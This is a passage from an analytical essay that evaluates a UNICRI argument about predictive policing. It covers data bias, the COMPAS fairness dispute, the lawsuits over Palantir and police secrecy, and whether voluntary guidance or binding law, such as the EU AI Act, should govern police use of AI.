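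Recent work has not solved this problem. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) treats Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened there and assumes the same reporting rate in every neighbourhood. The researchers list both assumptions as limitations and expect that the bias could change direction in longer simulations. A police force that checked its software for bias only once might therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

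*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a more modest method, which groups areas with similar crime records and flags any area whose reporting looks unusual for its group. This could help police decide where to look, but the researchers stress that the method does not estimate how much crime is missing from the data. Police can therefore detect some warning signs of bias in their data, but they cannot yet reliably remove it.

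### The comparison with COMPAS

McCarthy's only concrete evidence of bias concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether defendants reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score.

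Northpointe, the developer, replied that the scores were fair because they were about equally accurate for both races. In ProPublica's own figures, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended. ProPublica answered that things look very different to defendants the tool wrongly classifies as future criminals.

Both sides' figures were correct. In a hypothetical example, a tool labels defendants in two groups of 100, and its labels mean the same in both: 60% of people labelled "higher risk" reoffend, as do 30% of those labelled "low risk".

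| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 60 people, 36 reoffend | 30 people, 18 reoffend |
| Low risk | 40 people, 12 reoffend | 70 people, 21 reoffend |
| Non-reoffenders with a "higher risk" label | 24 of 52 (46%) | 12 of 61 (20%) |
| Reoffenders with a "low risk" label | 12 of 48 (25%) | 21 of 39 (54%) |

This tool is perfectly fair by Northpointe's measure but badly unfair by ProPublica's, because 48% of group 1 reoffend and only 39% of group 2 do. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot give each label the same chance of reoffending in both groups and also match their rates of false positives and false negatives, so someone has to decide which matters more.

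A later reanalysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset. Correcting it lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, but barely changes the error rates central to the dispute.

In the text that United Nations University published, McCarthy says that ProPublica concluded that "the data appeared to be biased", but ProPublica measured the tool's errors and largely accepted the data as accurate, counting a new arrest within two years as reoffending. If police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, those data are biased too, but ProPublica did not test that.

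COMPAS also scores people rather than places. A wrong score can help keep a particular person in jail, while a wrong crime forecast sends a patrol to a quiet block, where some residents may resent it and others may welcome it. Every defendant would prefer a low score, but a neighbourhood can suffer from too few patrols as well as too many. Unlike a crime forecast, a COMPAS score does not send officers to the places where they gather the next round of data. The comparison suits person-based tools such as Chicago's list much better. Oakland and Bogotá would have been better examples for crime maps, although the Bogotá study did not yet exist when McCarthy wrote.

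### Would the risks "trump any benefits"?

Read literally, McCarthy's conclusion about biased data would rule out nearly every forecasting tool, because police records are never a representative sample of crime. It would also rule out ordinary crime maps and analysts' judgement, which rely on the same records, and would contradict his advice to use predictive policing responsibly.

On a weaker reading, which avoids the contradiction, the risks outweigh the benefits when the bias is large enough to send police to substantially the wrong places and police can neither correct it nor limit the harm. The risks should then usually outweigh the benefits for forecasts built on drug arrests or stop and search. Burglary forecasts built on victims' reports could be worth the risks in a city where people report at similar rates everywhere, but probably not in one like Bogotá.

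On the weaker reading, the size of the benefits also matters. Brantingham and colleagues ask whether police would be negligent to ignore an accurate forecast for fear of bias. They might be if acting on it prevented a lot of crime, but trial results have been mixed. Akpinar and colleagues report that serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones in the Pittsburgh trial. The Shreveport trial found no clear reduction. Results like Shreveport's might not justify a bias that would be tolerable with results like Pittsburgh's.

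## Transparency, accountability and who should set the rules

Residents can judge whether a forecast's benefits justify its bias only if they know how police produce and use it. McCarthy complains that both are "all too often" hidden from view. PredPol's founders published their model, so anyone can see how it ranks the squares on a map, but the formula does not show whether officers who reach a marked square stay in the car or search teenagers.

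### The lawsuits in four cities

To support his complaint, McCarthy writes in the text published by United Nations University that police in Chicago, Los Angeles, New Orleans and New York were sued over Palantir's predictive policing tool, on grounds of bias and a lack of transparency. Each city had a relevant case, but only the one in Los Angeles fits this description well.

In June 2016 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, asked New York's police for records about predictive policing. Its questions began with Palantir, which the city had paid more than $2.5 million since 2012. The police refused to release anything, and the center sued that December. The police disclosed only after the lawsuit that they did not use Palantir for predictive policing. They had tested products from three other companies and then built their own software.

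In *Brennan Ctr. for Justice v New York City Police Dept* (2017), the police argued that anyone who knew the software's code and the weight it gave each variable could reproduce its predictions from public data, which would put officers at risk. They also argued that publishing the results of the three companies' trials would discourage other companies from offering their products. Judge Barbara Jaffe of the New York Supreme Court called this second argument "fatally speculative". She ordered the police to hand over their emails with the companies, the notes of the official who had developed the software, and its predictions, except those from the six months before the ruling. The Brennan Center had already dropped its request for the code.

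Jaffe refused access to the crime data behind the predictions because the center had asked for it too late in the case. Outsiders would need that data to test McCarthy's claim about bias, since crime-forecasting software can draw on arrest records and "stop and frisk" encounters (The Intercept, 2018). The police told the court they had found no record of any audit or internal review of predictive policing products. They released the last of about 2,600 pages in April 2019, nearly three years after the request and two months after McCarthy's essay.

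Security is some reason for police to keep the code and today's map secret, since a burglar could use either to avoid patrols. It is a much weaker reason to withhold last year's maps, and almost no reason to withhold the rules on what officers may do in a marked square.

In February 2018, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition sued for records it had requested nine months earlier about Operation LASER, a Los Angeles police programme that used Palantir's platform to forecast where crime would happen and who would commit it. The coalition wanted to know how police chose people for "chronic offender" bulletins and which databases Palantir searched. In its *Verified CPRA Petition*, it alleged that police did not tell people they were targets and gave them no way to ask for removal. The coalition also believed that the programme fed institutional racism, but it asked the court only to enforce California's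 public records law.

The journalist Ali Winston had asked the same force about Palantir's software, and joined a separate suit by ACLU SoCal, a civil liberties group, over how the force handled such requests. ACLU SoCal later announced a settlement. Another plaintiff, the historian Kelly Lytle Hernandez, said it would open a broad range of police records to the public.

The other two cases fit McCarthy's description less well. In 2017 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and independent journalists sued to obtain the algorithm behind the Strategic Subject List, according to View From The Ground's *Chicago's Criminal Justice Playbook*. Palantir had not built that algorithm, so the case concerned secrecy but not Palantir's tool.

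The New Orleans case was a criminal prosecution, not a lawsuit against the police. A jury had convicted Kentrell Hickerson of two gang-related conspiracies in 2016, and he was already seeking a new trial when his lawyer added a claim about Palantir. The lawyer argued that police had used the company's program to build the case and that prosecutors should have told the defence, Government Technology reported. Prosecutors replied that the software only brought together information from other sources, according to Techdirt's *New Orleans' Secret Predictive Policing Software Challenged In Court*. The trial court refused a new trial in July 2019. In 2020, the Louisiana Court of Appeal threw out one conviction because the jury had not been unanimous, and upheld the other. Its opinion, *State of Louisiana v. Kentrell Hickerson*, does not mention Palantir.

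These cases support McCarthy's claims about secrecy much more strongly than his claims about bias, since three were attempts to obtain records and the fourth was an attempt to overturn a conviction. The secrecy continued after he wrote the essay. In 2019 the Brennan Center sued the Los Angeles County sheriff's department for records about its predictive software, and in 2022 the county agreed to pay $185,000 to settle, according to HeySoCal's *LA County OKs settlement of lawsuit over sheriff's department records* (2022).

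### Four requirements for one patrol

McCarthy and Maria Eira, a colleague at UNICRI, defined the essay's four requirements a year later in *Towards Responsible AI Innovation*. They prepared the report after UNICRI and INTERPOL's second global meeting in July 2019.

The table applies their definitions to the earlier example of square B, where three burglaries in four days led the software to recommend a patrol.

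| Requirement | Definition | What it would mean for the patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The system's decisions do not have a discriminatory or unjust effect | Police audit where the software sends cars, and offer a remedy to people who suffer discrimination |
| Accountability | Someone is responsible for an action and can justify it satisfactorily | A named commander decides whether to follow the map and answers for the result |
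| Transparency | Those who run the system can state its purpose, model and data, and which decisions it makes automatically | Police disclose that the map forecasts burglary from a year of crime reports and uses no data about individuals |
| Explainability | Users can understand in non-technical terms what led to a particular output | Police tell officers that the three recent burglaries account for about 70% of today's estimated risk |

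Explainability is the easiest of these requirements to meet. McCarthy and Eira worry mainly about deep learning, where even the developers may not know why a system produced a result. PredPol's model is much simpler, though a forecast from HunchLab would be harder to explain because it can use many more inputs.

Fairness is the hardest. McCarthy and Eira warn that removing ethnicity from the data does not prevent discrimination if people of one ethnicity live in the same area, because their addresses then give the software much the same information. This is a serious problem for crime maps, which depend on addresses. Auditors would also lack an independent measure of crime for individual blocks. Even after a good audit, it is unclear what remedy police could offer a neighbourhood that had received too few patrols for years.

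McCarthy and Eira worry that nobody can take an autonomous system to court, and they call for clear liability rules. Patrol forecasts raise a more ordinary problem. Although the software doesn't stop or arrest anyone, an officer can blame the map, and the commander can blame the company that made it. A police force could largely prevent this by deciding in advance who is responsible when officers follow the forecast.

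McCarthy and Eira's definition of transparency leaves out much of what McCarthy complained about in the essay. It covers the system's purpose and design but not what officers do with its output. A force could answer every question on their list without revealing how many people it had searched in the marked squares. UNICRI's guide for police, *Decoding Transparency* (April 2026), has a better definition, which includes disclosure of decision-making, performance and outcomes.

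A forecast can also be transparent and explainable but still unfair. If burglary victims elsewhere in the city do not call the police, officers can accurately explain why the software chose B, even though a block with more burglaries gets no patrol.

### Privacy, discrimination and the presumption of innocence

McCarthy and Eira are more specific about human rights in *Towards Responsible AI Innovation* than McCarthy was in the essay. They warn that police AI can infringe the rights to privacy, equality and non-discrimination, and undermine principles such as the presumption of innocence.

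How serious the threat is depends on whether police forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. A map made from the addresses of past burglaries needs little personal information, but LASER combined large amounts of data about individuals, including people who had been in prison. Even a simple map can contribute to discrimination if officers using it repeatedly search people in the same minority neighbourhoods.

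Police put the presumption of innocence at risk when they treat a forecast as evidence against someone. The forecast for square B contains no information about who might commit a burglary, so police have no reason to suspect someone just for being there. At the hearing in New York, the Brennan Center raised a similar concern that police could use forecasts to help justify stops, searches and arrests.

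European law already gave people some protection when McCarthy wrote. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive, a data protection law from 2016, prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene. The directive also prohibits profiling that uses sensitive data and results in discrimination. McCarthy and Eira conclude that police must be able to explain each individual decision, not just how the system works in general. But the word "solely" leaves a gap, because a force can have an officer review each recommendation, and the officer may simply approve them all.

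### Giving affected people a say

McCarthy's proposal to give affected people a say could mean that police consult the residents of square B about patrols and then carry on as before. It could also mean that the elected city council must approve the software, so the residents' representatives could reject it.

McCarthy and Eira also recommend involving the public, particularly vulnerable groups, but they present this as a way to increase "social acceptance" of police AI, whereas the essay's aim is to give residents a say. A consultation in which residents reject the software fails at the first aim but may still achieve the second.

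McCarthy and Eira's main evidence on public opinion is a 2018 French survey of more than 2,000 people. Before predictive policing was explained to them, 59% were confident about police using it, and this rose to 87% after an explanation of about 150 words. McCarthy and Eira caution that terrorist attacks in France in the preceding years may have influenced the answers, and that some respondents may have misunderstood the technology. 44% of respondents justified it as a way to fight terrorism, which is not really its purpose.

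The survey results also call for caution because France's national police and gendarmerie colleges helped to run the survey, and a different 150-word explanation, about the disappointing trials or the risk of a feedback loop, might have had the opposite effect. The survey shows that a short explanation can change people's minds, but not that informed people support predictive policing. Public support also cannot settle questions of rights. In the same survey, 59% said they would accept an identity check based solely on predictive software, but the people stopped might have disagreed.

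UNICRI separates informing people from listening to them more clearly in its 2026 guide. It tells police to disclose their uses of AI well before they begin, to explain what they must keep secret and why, and to write transparency clauses into their contracts with suppliers. Such clauses might have prevented some of the arguments over trade secrets in New York. UNICRI also tells police to go beyond giving out information by working with communities on designs, explaining why they reject suggestions and being willing to change course.

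Much of this advice comes from interviews about a hypothetical system for monitoring crowds. The 52 interviewees were mainly experts in fields such as policing, human rights and communications, so the advice is better evidence of what specialists recommend than of what residents of heavily policed areas want. UNICRI also leaves the final decision with the police, who must explain themselves if they disagree with residents' objections but do not have to stop.

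Letting residents decide would also have problems. Burglary victims in B may want more patrols, while young men there who expect officers to search them may want fewer. Patrols sent to B are unavailable elsewhere, so people in other areas should have a vote too. An elected council can weigh these interests, but a minority that is subjected to most of the searches may still be outvoted, so it would also need legal protection.

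### Can police lead on ethics?

McCarthy closes by arguing that police are the hard case for the ethical use of AI because they tend to favour security over privacy, and that if they can lead on it, others will follow.

This preference for security is a reason not to leave the rules to the police. If they give too little weight to privacy, they will probably do the same when they write their own guidelines and judge whether they have followed them. This can happen even if they are honest, because a department held responsible for the number of burglaries will naturally notice a burglary it failed to prevent more than an unnecessary search.

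McCarthy could reply that restraint by the police would be especially impressive because it goes against their usual priorities. The people who run a hospital or bank might be embarrassed to have lower standards than the local police. But the police's example would persuade others only if they could see that the police had kept to their standards, and the lawsuits show how hard this was to check.

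Other professions had also begun work on rules for AI before McCarthy's essay appeared. The American Medical Association had advocated a regulatory framework for AI in health care since June 2018, and Singapore's financial regulator published principles for AI in finance that November. In *Towards Responsible AI Innovation* (2020), McCarthy and Eira give both examples, cite a count of 84 documents on AI ethics, and recommend that police learn from them.

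### Voluntary guidance and binding law

There is still a good case for voluntary guidance. Neither UNICRI nor INTERPOL can pass laws for the countries they work with, and INTERPOL alone had 194 members in 2020. Guidance can reach police in countries with no law on AI and cover practical matters that legislators may not understand well, such as what to ask a supplier. The police at the 2019 meeting said they needed this kind of help, and officers may be more willing to discuss a failed project with colleagues than with a regulator.

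McCarthy and Eira proposed a toolkit with step-by-step recommendations and a checklist, which they said should "under no circumstances" be compulsory or binding. They preferred this to guidelines or regulations because they wanted to encourage police to use AI and feared that "raising concerns regarding implementation" would weaken public acceptance. This is a poor reason to choose a format, since some of those concerns are justified.

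UNICRI and INTERPOL published the toolkit in 2023 and revised it in February 2024. According to UNICRI, an EU-funded follow-up project called AI-POL is meant to turn the toolkit's advice into practical support for participating agencies. In an October 2025 interview with the news agency Report, McCarthy emphasised that agencies should assess themselves.

Self-assessment can help a police force that wants to find its mistakes, but the American record gives little reason to rely on it alone. Four successive versions of Chicago's risk model went unevaluated, and New York's police found no audits of predictive policing products to release. Both departments could have examined their tools without a law or a toolkit.

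*Towards Responsible AI Innovation* contains a more promising idea, an external global body that would advise police on ethics and help to audit their systems. An outside auditor would not share a police force's reasons for overlooking problems. To be effective, though, it would need access to the force's data and some way to make the force act on its findings, and the recommendation provides for neither. The paper's other recommendations to policymakers and international organisations include an expert committee on legislation and guidance on when courts should admit evidence from AI. Together, the recommendations make up for the essay's lack of advice to governments.

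Binding law can provide both, but it has done so unevenly. The ban in the EU's AI Act does not cover burglary maps. It may not cover tools that also use other evidence, because it applies only to predictions based solely on profiling or personality. The Act imposes separate duties on "high-risk" systems, which include some police tools for assessing individuals, but in July 2026 the *National Law Review* reported that the EU had postponed those duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

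Santa Cruz, California, where police had been early users of PredPol, banned predictive policing in 2020. Some police agencies have imposed their own bans, according to the Igarapé Institute's *Implementing responsible and ethical use of crime prediction technologies*, so self-regulation does not always favour the technology. A ban avoids the difficulty of auditing biased records but gives up any benefit from better forecasts. That benefit may be small, given the weak evidence that forecasts reduce crime.

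Governments could also choose something between a ban and a voluntary checklist, such as allowing burglary maps only if police publish old forecasts, record every stop in the marked squares and submit to an outside audit. New York's experience suggests that such a law would need deadlines and penalties, since the Brennan Center waited more than a year for the last of its records even with a court order.
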